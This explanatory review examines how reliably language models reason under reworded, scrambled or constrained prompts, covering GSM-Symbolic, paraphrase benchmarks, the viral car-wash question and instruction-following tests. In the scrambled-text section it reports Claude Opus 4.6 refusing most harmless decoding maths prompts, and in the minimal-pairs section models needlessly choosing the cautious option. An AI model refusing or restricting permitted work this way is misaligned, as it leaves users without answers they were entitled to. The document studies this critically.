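### Details that might matter

*GSM-Symbolic* became best known for another test, which added a detail that supposedly didn't affect the answer. GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 94.9% to 63.0%, and the largest drop for any model was about 65%. Many people took this as proof that models only match patterns.

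*Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, reports a new attempt from March 2026. Apple hadn't released its questions, so Claude Opus 4.6 wrote new details, meant to be irrelevant, for 945 of the template questions. Many of these details were relevant. In one question, officials review three of Qasim's baskets and rule them worth two points each, not three. The marking scheme doesn't account for this, but a careful reader might well subtract three points from his total.

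A second model, GPT-5.5, judged only 117 of the 945 details truly irrelevant. One of these was a 15% discount on orders of 50 or more anchors, when the customer was buying fewer. Across all 945 questions, accuracy fell about as much as in Apple's experiment. On the 117 approved questions, GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5 each lost between zero and two points, which chance could explain. That is too few questions to reliably detect a real drop of three or four points, but enough to detect one of 32 points.

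GPT-4o's result is the most informative because the version tested was current when Apple published its paper. Its recovery must therefore be due to the choice of questions rather than newer training.

However, a detail that misleads the models under test may also mislead the model that judges relevance, and the filter would then throw out the questions that reveal the failure. A second, more lenient model kept 36% of the details, compared with the first model's 12%, and the drops were still indistinguishable from zero. But it was also a language model, and the two often disagreed. Having people judge the details would be a better check, as would testing Apple's own questions.

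### Prompt format

Even the layout of a prompt can change a model's accuracy. In *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023) changed only the formatting of prompts that contained a few worked examples. LLaMA-2-13B's accuracy differed by up to 76 points between formats. The effect remained with larger models, more examples and training to follow instructions.

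The 76 points are the gap between the best and worst formats in the most extreme case, so they don't measure the effect of an ordinary change of layout. For comparing models, it matters more that a format that suits one model often doesn't suit another. If a benchmark uses one fixed format, a model may score higher than another partly because the format suits it.

The same problem affects the Apple questions. Długosz and colleagues tried four other prompt styles on the eight models that had shown a significant change. For five of those models, the change was not significant under any of the four styles. Llama 3 8B returned many empty answers when the worked examples used new phrasing, and its accuracy fell sharply. The models all have fewer than 30 billion parameters and date from 2024 or earlier, so neither study shows how much formatting matters for current frontier models.

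### When the paraphrase is wrong

All these comparisons assume that the two wordings are equivalent. Thomas and Thomas (2026) checked that assumption in *FormInv* and found mistakes in their own test. They had GPT-4o write several kinds of paraphrases of true theorems from a library of computer-checked mathematics. Nine models then judged whether each statement was true or false.

All the models did badly on paraphrases that changed connecting phrases such as "if and only if". People checked 15 of these and found that seven were not equivalent to the original, because GPT-4o had turned a statement that holds in one direction into a claim that it holds in both. For example, a number that divides two others also divides their sum. The reverse is false, because 2 divides 3 + 5 but neither 3 nor 5. A model that rejects the reverse claim is right but is marked wrong under the answer key. Removing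 the seven faulty items cut the failure rate on this kind of paraphrase from 22.2% to about 11%.

To find such errors with little effort, Thomas and Thomas flag a paraphrase when most models fail it but pass the original. They applied the method to the existing benchmark MathCheck and found mistakes in 4 of its 129 groups of questions. Without those four groups, GPT-4o fell from second to last among the four models compared. The method can't detect a faulty paraphrase whose marked answer happens to be right. It also flags good paraphrases when the models share a real weakness, so someone still has to read the flagged items.

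Real failures remained after this cleaning. All the models recognised the same 43 theorems as true in their original wording, but Claude Haiku 4.5 rejected at least one valid paraphrase for 18 of them (41.9%), and DeepSeek V3 did so for only two (4.7%). These percentages count a theorem as flipped if any one of about six paraphrases fails. If the paraphrases failed independently, a failure rate of about 9% per paraphrase would produce Haiku's figure, and less than 1% would produce DeepSeek's.

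Thomas and Thomas also checked whether the flips were random by running each item eight times. They counted a flip as systematic if the model answered a paraphrase correctly in at most two runs. On this stricter measure, Haiku 4.5 flipped on 35.4% of the theorems it knew, Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 10.6% and DeepSeek V3 on 4.0%. Random variation therefore explains very little of Haiku's result. With about 50 theorems, the differences between most of the other models are too small to rank them.

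The models also failed on different kinds of rewording. Sonnet 4.6 failed 16.7% of the items whose only change was a reversed comparison, such as 0 ≤ √*x* for √*x* ≥ 0, while GPT-4o failed none of them. GPT-4o did worse than Sonnet when a definition replaced a term, such as "has exactly two positive divisors" for "prime". Some types of rewording have only about two dozen items, so the exact percentages are unreliable.

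Seven of the nine models had to answer within 20 tokens, which is too few to work anything out, so their results may not apply when they can write out their reasoning. The two reasoning models didn't have this limit, but DeepSeek R1 still flipped on 18.4% of the theorems it knew and o4-mini on 10.0%.

### Equivalent but not equally hard

Two questions with the same answer can differ in difficulty. In *Representation Robustness under Executable Reasoning Constraints in Large Language Models*, Nath, Graf and colleagues (2026) gave models the same algebra problems in several forms. In one story, George takes a bus out of town at 20 miles per hour and walks back at 3. The round trip takes six hours, and the model has to find how far he rode. Another form gives the model only the equation to solve, *x*(1/20 + 1/3) = 6.

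The five models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, often got a problem right in one form and wrong in another, although the average differences in accuracy were modest. But the story version takes an extra step, because the solver must first set up the equation. The models also had to give only the final answer, and any explanation counted as an error. Some of the inconsistent results may therefore come from the difficulty of turning the story into an equation or from the format rule, not from sensitivity to wording.

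The same issue arises in advanced mathematics. *MathAdv* (Yuan, Sehwag and colleagues, 2026) collects 321 university-level problems and includes expert rewrites of 30 of them. Models had to write proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. In one example, the original task is to prove that the weighted averages of three points fill a certain triangle. The rewritten task is to prove that the triangle is the smallest convex set containing those points. A standard theorem connects the two statements, but a model has to know that theorem, find it in Lean's library or prove it.

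| Model | Solved only the original | Solved only the rewritten version |
|---|---|---|
| Goedel-Prover-V2 | 6 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 4 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 3 | 1 |
| GPT-5.4 | 2 | 1 |

In the table, the 14 systems together had 46 cases of solving a problem only in its original form and 20 of solving it only in its rewritten form. No system had more of the latter. This is some evidence that the rewritten versions were harder for them, though the systems all attempted the same 30 problems and many of the systems are variants of one another. The counts for any single model are very small. If both outcomes were equally likely, a 6 to 0 split in either direction would happen about 3% of the time, and a 2 to 1 split is uninformative.

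Yuan and colleagues interpret the gap as a sign that models depend on how a problem is presented. But they don't report how often results flip when a model is run again on identical text, and the convex-set example suggests that some rewritten problems require an extra step. Running the originals twice would show how much of the gap is noise, and having mathematicians write Lean proofs of both versions would show how much comes from extra steps.

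### Scrambled text

In *Robust Reasoning Benchmark*, Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues (2026) changed the text much more drastically while keeping the mathematics and the answers fixed. They applied 13 transformations to problems from the 2024 and 2025 AIME. Some add or replace words, for instance by inserting "not not" before adjectives or swapping terms for their opposites. Others write the text backwards, mix two problems together letter by letter, or lay the letters out in a zigzag on a grid. The prompts include instructions for recovering the original text, except for "not not", which needs no explanation.

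Average accuracy across the transformations fell by 3% for GPT-5.4, 8% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 52% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 53% for Nemotron-7B, a far smaller open-weight model. Claude's drop came mostly from refusals, as it declined to work on most of the prompts that involved manipulating symbols. Golikov and colleagues suspect that its safety filters mistook the scrambled text for an attempt to get round its restrictions, but they didn't test that explanation. A refusal leaves the user without an answer, but it doesn't show whether the model could have solved the problem, so the similar averages don't mean that Claude is as fragile as Nemotron-7B.

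All eight models coped fairly well with added or substituted words, but the open-weight models struggled when sentences, words or letters were in reverse order or the text was on a grid. They did especially badly when a transformation split words into single characters. Two of them, Qwen3-30B and a 70-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, scored 0% both when the letters of two problems alternated and when the text was on a zigzag grid. A likely reason is that scrambling breaks up familiar tokens.

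Reading direction also affected accuracy. Gemini 3.1 Pro got 99% of the 2024 problems right when the text ran back and forth along the rows of a grid, but 65% when it ran up and down the columns. Qwen3-30B dropped from 16% to about 1%.

Golikov and colleagues tested no people to support their claim that the decoding is trivial for a person with pen and paper, and copying out a long problem letter by letter is slow and error-prone. They also capped each answer at 32,000 tokens and counted any that hit the limit as wrong. On one transformation, Nemotron-7B used 27,000 tokens on average and got nothing right, so the limit may have contributed to some models' failures. A fairer test of reasoning would score only the problems whose original text the model had recovered correctly.

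### Frontier and open-weight models

GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro still solve most of the problems when they have to decode scrambled text first, while the five open-weight models in the benchmark lose far more accuracy. Claude Opus 4.6 doesn't fit this pattern because it often refuses to answer.

Ordinary paraphrase doesn't separate open-weight models from closed ones in the same way. In the test by Thomas and Thomas, the most stable of the nine models was the open-weight DeepSeek V3, and the least stable was the closed Claude Haiku 4.5. Yet Haiku lost only 1.3 points on Kutakh's school maths problems, where it could write out its working. So a model may handle new names in an easy sum but still reject a reworded theorem when it has to answer at once.

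The evidence no longer supports the large drops that made these tests famous, at least for frontier models. The 2024 result on irrelevant details depends heavily on which details count as irrelevant, and the remaining failures on valid paraphrases are smaller and vary by model. But GPT-5.4 got its result on scrambled text at a very high reasoning setting, and none of these studies tested the newest frontier models on a large set of carefully checked paraphrases, with repeat runs to measure noise. It is therefore still unknown how often ordinary rewording changes those models' answers.

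## Why did models advise walking to the car wash?

Models can get a question wrong even when nobody has edited it. In February 2026 a question about washing a car became the best-known example of an unstated condition. *The Model Says Walk* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) traces it to a post of 15 February on the social network Mastodon. The user wanted to wash a car and asked whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away. All four chat assistants in the post recommended walking, which would leave the car at home.

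Four days later Opper, a company that sells access to many language models through one gateway, published a larger test. Wunderlich's *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models* made each model choose "walk" or "drive" and give a reason. On a single run, 11 of the 53 chose to drive. Over ten further runs, only five chose it every time: Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite, Gemini 3 Flash, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok-4. GPT-5 was right seven times out of ten, and 33 models were never right. Ten runs are too few to prove that a model is reliable, since one that is right 80% of the time would still get a perfect score about one time in nine.

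Nearly all the wrong answers gave the same reasons: 50 metres is a short distance, and walking saves fuel. The reasoning in some of the right answers was no better. On its first run, Perplexity's Sonar recommended driving on the grounds that walking burns calories and that producing the food to replace them pollutes more than driving 50 metres. All ten of its later runs included the same argument but recommended walking.

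Wunderlich also had a company called Rapidata put the question to 10,000 people, with the same two options, and 71.5% said drive. He writes that this beats 48 of the 53 models, but his scores show seven models doing better than people, so the number is 46. GPT-5, which got seven out of ten, is too close to call. Anyone who answered without reading the question would pull the result towards 50%, so the share of people who would get it right if they paid attention may be higher.

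Some people blamed the question for leaving too much out, according to IBM's *The viral “car wash” LLM challenge doesn’t mean what you think*. They have a point, because someone who asks whether to walk or drive seems to believe that both would work, and a helpful listener might look for a situation in which they do, such as the car already being at the car wash. Claude Opus 4.5 may have assumed this when it advised walking there and then driving the car through. But most of the reasons the models gave were about distance and fuel, not where the car was.

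### How much does the distance matter?

A model can recommend driving without taking into account that the car has to be at the car wash. Opper's *I want to wash my car*, a later poll of models, changed the distance to 8,500 metres, and 44 of 46 votes were for driving. Two of Amazon's models explained that this was too far to walk, a reason that would apply just as well to an errand that didn't require the car, such as buying coffee.

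Li and colleagues measured how much the answer depends on the distance and how much on the need for the car. They used seven open-weight models, because these let researchers read off the exact probability of each possible next word. After each question they added the word "Final:", so that the model had to answer at once, and calculated a score from the natural logarithms of two probabilities:

*s* = log P(walk) − log P(drive)

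A score of zero means that "walk" and "drive" are equally likely. The score is positive when "walk" is more likely and negative when "drive" is. At +2.2, for example, "walk" is about nine times as likely as "drive".

They then asked the question at 14 distances, from 10 metres to 100 kilometres, and asked about going to a coffee shop at the same distances for comparison. The coffee score should start above zero and fall as the walk gets longer. The car-wash score should always be below zero, because driving is right at every distance. If the need for the car determined the answer, the car-wash curve would be flat.

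In all seven models, the preference for walking weakened with distance in much the same way whether or not the errand required the car, with a correlation of 0.80 to 0.97 between the two curves. Needing the car lowered the walking scores by an average of 2.0 to 10.1, depending on the model. But six models still preferred walking short distances for errands that required the car, and switched to driving only somewhere between 200 metres and 3 kilometres.

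The seventh, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, preferred driving at every distance. On the original question alone, it would seem to have understood the problem. But its preference for walking was weak to begin with, at only +0.9 for a coffee shop 10 metres away. The need for the car lowered its score by 2.5 on average, so its score for a car wash 10 metres away should be roughly

0.9 − 2.5 = −1.6

which favours driving. The measured score was −2.1, because the shift at 10 metres was somewhat larger than the average. The much smaller Qwen3-4B had an average shift of 10.1, four times as large. It still recommended walking, because its coffee score at 10 metres was +26.7. On this scale, the model that got the question wrong responded more strongly to the need for the car than the model that got it right.

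Two similar errands, filling the tank at a petrol station and replacing a flat tyre at a tyre shop, gave similar curves. On the tyre question, GPT-OSS-120B's average shift was only 0.5, and its score at 10 metres was +0.4, in favour of walking. The tyre question is a weaker test, though, because driving on a flat tyre is a bad idea. Li and colleagues use driving on a flat tyre elsewhere as an example of a plan whose precondition isn't met.

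The shift can also be large enough to lead to the right answer. When the errand was to bring home a heavy purchase, four of six models chose correctly at every distance, although their curves still sloped.

Li and colleagues describe the shift as roughly constant, but that is less certain than the slope. A much flatter car-wash curve could still correlate strongly with the coffee curve, because correlation measures whether two curves rise and fall together, not whether they are equally steep. For Qwen3-8B, the gap between the curves is 8.8 at 10 metres but averages only 4.9, so the need for the car shifts the model's score more at some distances than at others. Even so, its car-wash score at 10 metres is +5.0, a clear preference for walking.

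A bigger limitation is that the scores show what a model would answer before writing anything else. GPT-OSS-120B preferred driving in this experiment, but when it had to give reasons in Wunderlich's test, it chose driving in only one of ten runs. So the curves don't fully explain the advice that people got from chat assistants.

### Which conditions do models miss?

To see how common such failures are, Li and colleagues wrote a test of 500 everyday prompts. In 142 of them, an unstated condition rules out the tempting option. Fourteen models wrote free-form answers to each prompt ten times, and another language model graded them. Average accuracy on the 142 prompts was 84.2%, but it depended on the type of condition:

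| Type of condition | Example | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Presence | The car has to be at the car wash. | 61.5% |
| Procedural | The shop is closed. | 81.7% |
| Scope | A petrol station doesn't repair tyres. | 83.9% |
| Capability | Nobody can carry a sofa home on foot. | 91.0% |
| Validity | The car has a flat tyre. | 93.3% |

Presence conditions were the hardest type for 12 of the 14 models. Scores on them ranged from 29.4% for Llama 4 Scout to 91.1% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, with GPT-5.4 at 60.6%. Judging by the percentages, only 18 prompts were of this type, so the exact scores are uncertain, but the gap between this type and the others is large and appears in most models.

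As in the distance experiment, the detail that favoured the wrong option affected the models' answers. Nineteen scenarios came in three versions. In one scenario, for example, the car wash was 50 metres away, a ten-minute walk away or two miles away. Accuracy rose from 70.0% to 76.1% and then 84.3% as that detail became weaker.

The test also has 141 prompts rewritten so that the condition no longer applies. Average accuracy on these was only 73.9%, which suggests that models sometimes choose the cautious option when they don't need to. But most of the rewrites changed more than the condition. In one, getting the car washed before a road trip became picking up a gift card for a friend's birthday. The researchers checked 100 pairs of original and rewritten prompts, and only four were close enough to count as minimal pairs.

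### A hundred minimal pairs

Li and colleagues therefore built a second test from 100 minimal pairs. In one pair, changing a couch to a lamp, which a person can carry, reverses the better choice and leaves the rest of the question unchanged. In July 2026, ten models answered both versions of each pair seven times, choosing between two labelled options.

Because the options were labelled, the researchers also didn't need a language model to grade the answers. When they tried GPT-5.4 as a grader and gave it the condition from the unedited version, it marked 95 of 96 correct answers to the edited version as wrong.

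The main measure is selectivity, which is how much more often a model chooses the action that the condition requires when the condition applies than when it doesn't:

selectivity = P(required action | condition applies) − P(same action | condition doesn't apply)

GPT-5.4 chose the required action in 92% of trials where the condition applied and in 31% where it didn't. Its selectivity, the difference between those rates, is 0.61. For the people who checked the pairs, selectivity is 0.965 − 0.098, or about 0.87.

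| | Condition applies | Condition doesn't apply | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.99 | 0.12 | 0.88 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.96 | 0.12 | 0.84 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.99 | 0.17 | 0.83 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.00 | 0.18 | 0.82 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 0.99 | 0.19 | 0.80 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.94 | 0.23 | 0.71 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.90 | 0.25 | 0.65 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.87 | 0.24 | 0.64 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.92 | 0.31 | 0.61 |
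| Llama 4 Scout | 0.80 | 0.39 | 0.41 |
| Human raters | 0.96 | 0.10 | 0.87 |

The first column is the usual kind of benchmark score, and it can be very misleading. A model that recommended driving for every errand would always get the car-wash question right and would score 100% on any set of similar questions. But it would also recommend driving to someone who only wanted to buy a gift card at the car wash, so its selectivity would be 1 − 1 = 0, the same as that of a model that tossed a coin.

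No real model is that extreme, but each of the ten chose the cautious action needlessly more often than it missed a condition that applied, so the first column overstates how well they all did. Claude Opus 4.6 never missed a condition, but it ranks fourth on selectivity. If both halves of the test count equally, GPT-5.4's accuracy falls from 92% to about 80%.

Selectivity treats the two errors as equally bad, though one is often worse. Someone who walks to the car wash can't wash the car, while someone who drives home with a lamp only wastes a little fuel. An adviser who isn't sure of the facts might reasonably lean towards recommending driving. So although selectivity is a good measure of whether an answer depends on the condition, it doesn't reliably show how much harm the advice would do.

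Models again missed presence conditions most often, which make up 16 of the 100 pairs. They chose the required action in 73% of trials on these pairs, compared with 92% to nearly 100% for the other types. GPT-5.4 chose it in only 47%, but got every pair of the other types right when the condition applied.

Li and colleagues' conclusion that "frontier models have not solved the car-wash problem" is too broad, because Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro chose correctly in all the presence scenarios where the condition applied, and DeepSeek V4 Pro and Kimi K2.5 did so in 96% of trials. Nearly all of the four models' remaining errors were cases of needless caution.

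The human score of 0.87 is probably too high, because the researchers calculated it from the same ratings they used to select the questions. They kept a pair only if at least four of five raters agreed on the better action in each version. This meant that people had to choose the required action at least 80% of the time when the condition applied and at most 20% of the time when it didn't, so their selectivity could not fall below 0.6, however confusing people find such questions in general. The final test includes 100 of the 141 candidate pairs. The viral car wash question may not be among them, because a scenario that failed the raters' check has the same number as the car wash scenario in the 500-prompt test.

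The raters were also 22 trained annotators, not a cross-section of the public. A new group of people answering the same 100 pairs would give a fairer comparison. For now, DeepSeek V4 Pro scores slightly above the raters, and the margins of error for DeepSeek R1, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 include the raters' score.

### Noticing the problem and carrying on

Some models mention that the car may need to be at the wash, then ignore this. In Wunderlich's test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 said that driving might make sense if the car had to go through an automatic wash, but chose walking. *The Carwash Test, Part II*, by chorrocks, describes a similar case from April, in which DeepSeek R1 reached the right answer in its reasoning but then treated the question as a riddle and recommended walking.

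In *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?*, Wu, Xue and colleagues (2026) studied this on a larger scale. They use "salience bias" to mean a model's tendency to work with conspicuous details, especially numbers, while overlooking what the task requires. Their benchmark has 1,145 tasks that can't be done as described, such as filling a battery-electric car at a petrol station or carrying water in a slotted spoon. Each task includes numbers that could prompt a model to calculate. To pass, a model must point out the problem and not produce a plan that ignores it.

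Claude Opus 4.7 did best of the 12 models, with 54.8%, followed by GPT-5.5 with 45.5%. Eight models scored below 30%. These scores are far lower than those on the minimal pairs, but the tests are different. The tasks here are impossible, so the model has to challenge the request, whereas in the pairs one of the two options always works. Wu and colleagues also kept only prompts that a strong reasoning model had already failed, and rewrote the ones it had answered correctly. As with Unpuzzles, the scores therefore don't show how common such failures are.

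The main results also don't include matching versions in which the task is possible. A model that objected to every plan might therefore score very well, just as a model that always says "drive" does well on the car-wash question. High scores on this benchmark would need the same check that Li and colleagues applied.

Wu and colleagues report that when GLM-5.1 recognised the problem, it complied with the request 86.2% of the time. But their calculation leaves out the answers in which the model recognised the problem and refused. These made up 27.1% of all its answers, while it recognised the problem but complied in 44.0%. Including the refusals lowers the compliance rate to about 62%. For Claude Opus 4.7, it lowers the rate from 53.1% to about 20%. So models do sometimes carry on after noticing that a task is impossible, but less often than Wu and colleagues report, and the best model usually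 refuses.

For four of the models, Wu and colleagues took the cases where the model had recognised the problem but complied anyway, and asked about the underlying fact on its own. More than 90% of the new answers were correct. The researchers infer that the models have the relevant knowledge but don't apply it. This is reasonable for the cases they re-tested, but the models had already mentioned the problem in those, so the result is weak evidence about the many cases where they never mentioned it.

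Models also did worse on prompts with more irrelevant numbers. This fits the idea that numbers lead them to calculate, though prompts with more numbers may be harder in other ways.

### Which models now say "drive"?

Chris Hay, a scientist at IBM, told the company's magazine that the models that fail are typically small or have thinking mode switched off. Wunderlich's results only partly fit this. The reasoning version of Grok-4.1 was right eight times out of ten, while the non-reasoning version was never right. But Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite, a small model, was right every time, and Kimi K2 Thinking was right only twice.

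Another IBM scientist, Marina Danilevsky, said in the same article that the example no longer works because models have learned it. That can't be true of all models. Opper asked the original question again after its February test, in a poll also titled *I want to wash my car*, and 37 of 50 votes were for walking. The models polled included older and smaller ones such as Llama 4 Scout.

The evidence of consistently correct answers is still strongest for the five models that had perfect scores in February. For other models, the answer can depend on the surrounding prompt. In *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality*, Jo (2026) raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's score from 0% to 85% with a structured prompt. *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026) found that such a prompt worked every time on Sonnet 4.6 when used by itself, but at most 30% of the time inside a longer prompt.

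A correct answer to this one question is weak evidence that a model can answer others like it. In Opper's *I have a car I need to wash*, a small poll with slightly different wording, GPT-5.4 recommended driving and correctly explained that the car has to be at the car wash. Yet in the minimal pairs, it chose correctly in fewer than half of the trials where something had to be present. It may have learned the famous example from the web, or that question may be easier for it than others of its type. Testing these explanations would take new questions about things that have to be brought along, each paired with a version in which they can be left at home.

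## Why do models break instructions while solving the task?

Models also break constraints that are stated plainly in the prompt, unlike the unstated condition in the car-wash question. In an example from *RAIN-Merging* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a small reasoning model trained on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1 was asked to write song lyrics about a socio-economic problem, in English and all in lowercase. It wrote the lyrics in lowercase but put capitalized headings such as "Verse 1" and "Chorus" above them, even though its reasoning had included a reminder to keep every character lowercase.

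### How programs check instructions

IFEval, a benchmark from 2023, uses only constraints that a short program can check, unlike a request for good lyrics, which people may judge differently. Its 541 prompts contain 834 constraints of 25 types, such as avoiding commas, writing a certain number of words or ending with an exact phrase.

The per-constraint score is the share of all constraints that the model met, and the per-prompt score is the share of prompts on which it met every constraint. One stray comma can therefore make a prompt count as failed under the per-prompt score, even if the model met the other two constraints. Each score also has a loose version, in which the program first removes things like formatting marks and a polite opening line.

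None of these scores measures whether the model did the task. Goldstein, Belfer and colleagues (2026) point out in *LIFT* that IFEval checks only the constraints. A response without commas passes a no-commas prompt even if it doesn't answer the question.

The per-prompt score falls quickly as constraints accumulate. Suppose a model meets each constraint 95% of the time, and failing one makes it no more or less likely to fail another. Its chance of meeting all ten constraints in a prompt is then

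0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60

If failures are independent, a model would have to meet each of ten instructions about 99.5% of the time to meet all ten 95% of the time. If it met each one 95% of the time, it would meet all ten 95% of the time when the failures always occurred together, but only 50% of the time when no two occurred in the same answer.

In *When Built-in Thinking Helps and Hurts* (Senthil Kumar, 2026), Qwen3-14B with thinking mode off met 82.7% of IFEval's constraints. Each prompt has one to three constraints, so if failures were independent and all constraints equally hard, the model would meet every constraint in about 75% of prompts. It did so in 76.5%. For the much smaller Qwen3-1.7B, the same calculation gives about 60%, and the measured score was 62.5%. By this rough check, failures coincide slightly more often than chance would predict, but independence is a good approximation for prompts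 with two or three constraints. These results don't show whether that holds for prompts with ten.

### Scores on newer benchmarks

IFEval no longer separates the best models well. Claude Sonnet 4.5 met 93.5% of IFEval's constraints in tests reported in *On the Paradoxical Interference between Instruction-Following and Task Solving* (Qi, Peng and colleagues, 2026). In *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following*, Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues (2025) argue that most models overfit to a small set of constraints, learning to meet familiar ones rather than constraints in general. Their benchmark, IFBench, uses 58 new types of constraint. On *IFBench Benchmark*, an undated leaderboard from the independent testing company Artificial Analysis, Grok 4.3 ranks first with 83.3%, followed by Grok 4.20 and MiniMax-M3 with 82.9% each.

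Small models do far worse. The model that wrote the lyrics scored 55.5% on IFEval and 17.7% on IFBench. Overfitting could explain that gap, but IFBench's new constraints may also be harder.

LIFT-Bench, which Goldstein and colleagues at the company AI21 Labs released in October 2026, has models write whole documents. In most of its tasks, each constraint applies to one section. One prompt, for example, asks for a document about the Ice Hockey World Championships whose section on history has to be in German and use the word "tournament" at least three times. In the remaining tasks, every constraint applies to the whole document. The score is roughly the average share of constraints met:

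| Model | Constraints on single sections | Constraints on the whole document |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 96% | 71% |
| Kimi K3 | 95% | 84% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 94% | 81% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 94% | 66% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 90% | 72% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 88% | 65% |
| GLM-5.3 | 86% | 60% |
| Qwen3.8 | 86% | 73% |
| GPT-5 nano | 59% | 71% |

Even with a score of 96%, GPT-5.5 could produce many flawed documents. If a document had 20 equally weighted constraints and failures were independent, a model with that score would meet all of them only 44% of the time. The scores are also approximate, because a language model judges the constraints on content and its verdicts often differ from people's (its F1 score was 0.73, where 1 is perfect agreement).

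Eight of the nine models did worse when the constraints covered the whole document, even though those tasks have far fewer constraints. One likely reason is that a longer text gives a model more chances to make a mistake. If a model told not to use commas still uses one every 1,000 words on average, a 200-word section has about an 82% chance of containing none, but a 2,000-word document has only a 14% chance. GPT-5 nano is the exception, perhaps because additional constraints lower its score more. On short documents, it scored 71% on the tasks with the fewest constraints per section and 47% on those with the most, while GPT-5.5 dropped only from 97% to 93%.

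Constraints in other sections also interfere, though only slightly for the best models. Goldstein and colleagues held the number of constraints on a section fixed and added more elsewhere in the document. Each increase lowered the section's score by an average of 5.5% for GPT-5 nano, 1.5% for GPT-5.5 and 0.4% for Claude Opus 4.8.

### Instructions about the reasoning itself

Models break instructions much more often when the instructions apply to their thinking than when they apply to reasoning in the visible response. *ReasonIF* (Kwon, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) tested six open models on 300 questions, mostly in maths and science. Each question came with one constraint: use a certain language, stay under a word limit, end with a set disclaimer, use the data format JSON, write only in capitals, or avoid commas. In one condition, the constraint applied to the model's thinking. In the other,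 it applied to an explanation of its reasoning that the model had to give in the visible response.

The six models met 15.6% of the constraints on their thinking and 57.3% of those on their visible explanations. DeepSeek-R1 always thought in the requested language, but none of the models ever thought in JSON or in capitals. In one example, DeepSeek-R1 was told to use fewer than five words of reasoning to add 10 and 5. It used up the limit restating the instruction, then gave the right answer.

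The word limits probably exaggerate the gap. Kwon and colleagues based them on the length of GPT-OSS-120B's reasoning, which is usually the shortest of the six models', so the other models had to shorten their reasoning drastically. But the models followed all six kinds of constraint better in the visible explanation than in their reasoning.

Models are able to follow some of the instructions they break. GPT-OSS-20B never wrote its reasoning in capitals until Kwon and colleagues trained it further on just 238 examples of corrected reasoning. It then did so 35% of the time, and its compliance over all six constraints rose from 11% to 27%. With more training, compliance reached 44%, but accuracy on the questions fell from 77% to 68%. That could mean the constraints compete with the task, though Kwon and colleagues attribute the loss to overfitting, since the training questions came from a different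 source.

The models also complied less on the harder question sets, which again suggests competition. But there were only five sets, so the evidence is weak.

The 15.6% figure doesn't show how often chat assistants ignore ordinary requests, because most requests concern the answer, not the reasoning. A user who asks for lyrics without capitals probably doesn't mind capitals in the reasoning.

### Which constraints does thinking mode help?

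Thinking mode helps models meet some constraints and makes them worse at others. Senthil Kumar ran IFEval on five sizes of Qwen3, with thinking mode on and off. Turning it on lowered the per-prompt score by 0.6 to 3.5 points, yet 10% to 20% of prompts changed from pass to fail or the reverse. Some of those changes may be noise, but Kumar couldn't measure it with the repeat runs because the models always chose their most likely next token.

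The direction of the change depended on the type of constraint. Senthil Kumar sorted the types into three groups and then tested four models from another family, Tencent's Hunyuan. The table shows the change in the share of constraints met, in percentage points, when thinking mode is turned on:

| Group | Examples | Qwen3 | Qwen3, answers of similar length | Hunyuan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planning | Number of words, frequency of a letter | +5.3 | +3.6 to +4.7 | +10.6 to +20.1 |
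| Precision | No commas, all capitals, exact closing phrase | −8.5 | −1.6 to −2.3 | −5.3 to −9.6 |
| Neutral | Forbidden words, number of bullet points | +0.6 | 0.0 to +1.9 | +1.6 to +4.1 |

Senthil Kumar used the Qwen3 models' results to form the groups, so the Qwen3 columns can't confirm the pattern. The Hunyuan column is an independent test, and all four models show the same pattern. The averaging differs between the two families, so we can compare the direction of the changes but not their size.

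Longer answers explain much of the harm to precision. Thinking mode lengthened the average answer by 11 to 67 words, depending on the model, which created more chances for a stray comma or capital. Among pairs of answers of similar length, the loss was about two points, down from 8.5 across all pairs. But this comparison left out 42% to 76% of the pairs, including those whose lengths differed most, so it may understate the remaining harm.

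Reasoning about a constraint doesn't guarantee that a model will meet it. Senthil Kumar used a search-relevance model to estimate how closely the reasoning addressed each constraint. For planning constraints, the estimate barely predicted whether the answer would comply. It was highest, on average, in the 39 cases where a model met the constraint without thinking mode and broke it with thinking mode. Models likewise identify the changed condition in an altered puzzle and then override it.

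Another experiment copied a model's internal activity from the mode in which it met a constraint into the mode in which it failed, but only for the stage when the model reads the prompt. At least one such replacement fixed 52% of 156 precision failures but only 31% of 59 planning failures. Some of the damage to precision therefore seems to arise before the model writes any reasoning. The benefit for planning depends more on the written reasoning.

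### Constraints the answer already meets

A constraint can also cost a model the right answer, even when its earlier answer already satisfied it. Qi and colleagues took questions that a model had solved and turned features of its correct answer into constraints. If the answer happened to have six sentences and contain the word "speed", for instance, the new prompt might ask for six sentences and that word. They added five constraints to each question, one each for length, keywords, style, method and structure, and measured how many of the questions the model still got right:

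| Model | Maths | Questions combining several facts | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 96.7% | 85.0% | 92.6% |
| Qwen3-235B | 97.8% | 83.2% | 84.7% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 94.8% | 77.4% | 90.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 84.5% | 73.0% | 86.6% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 80.7% | 74.5% | 74.8% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 94.3% | 83.6% | 50.8% |

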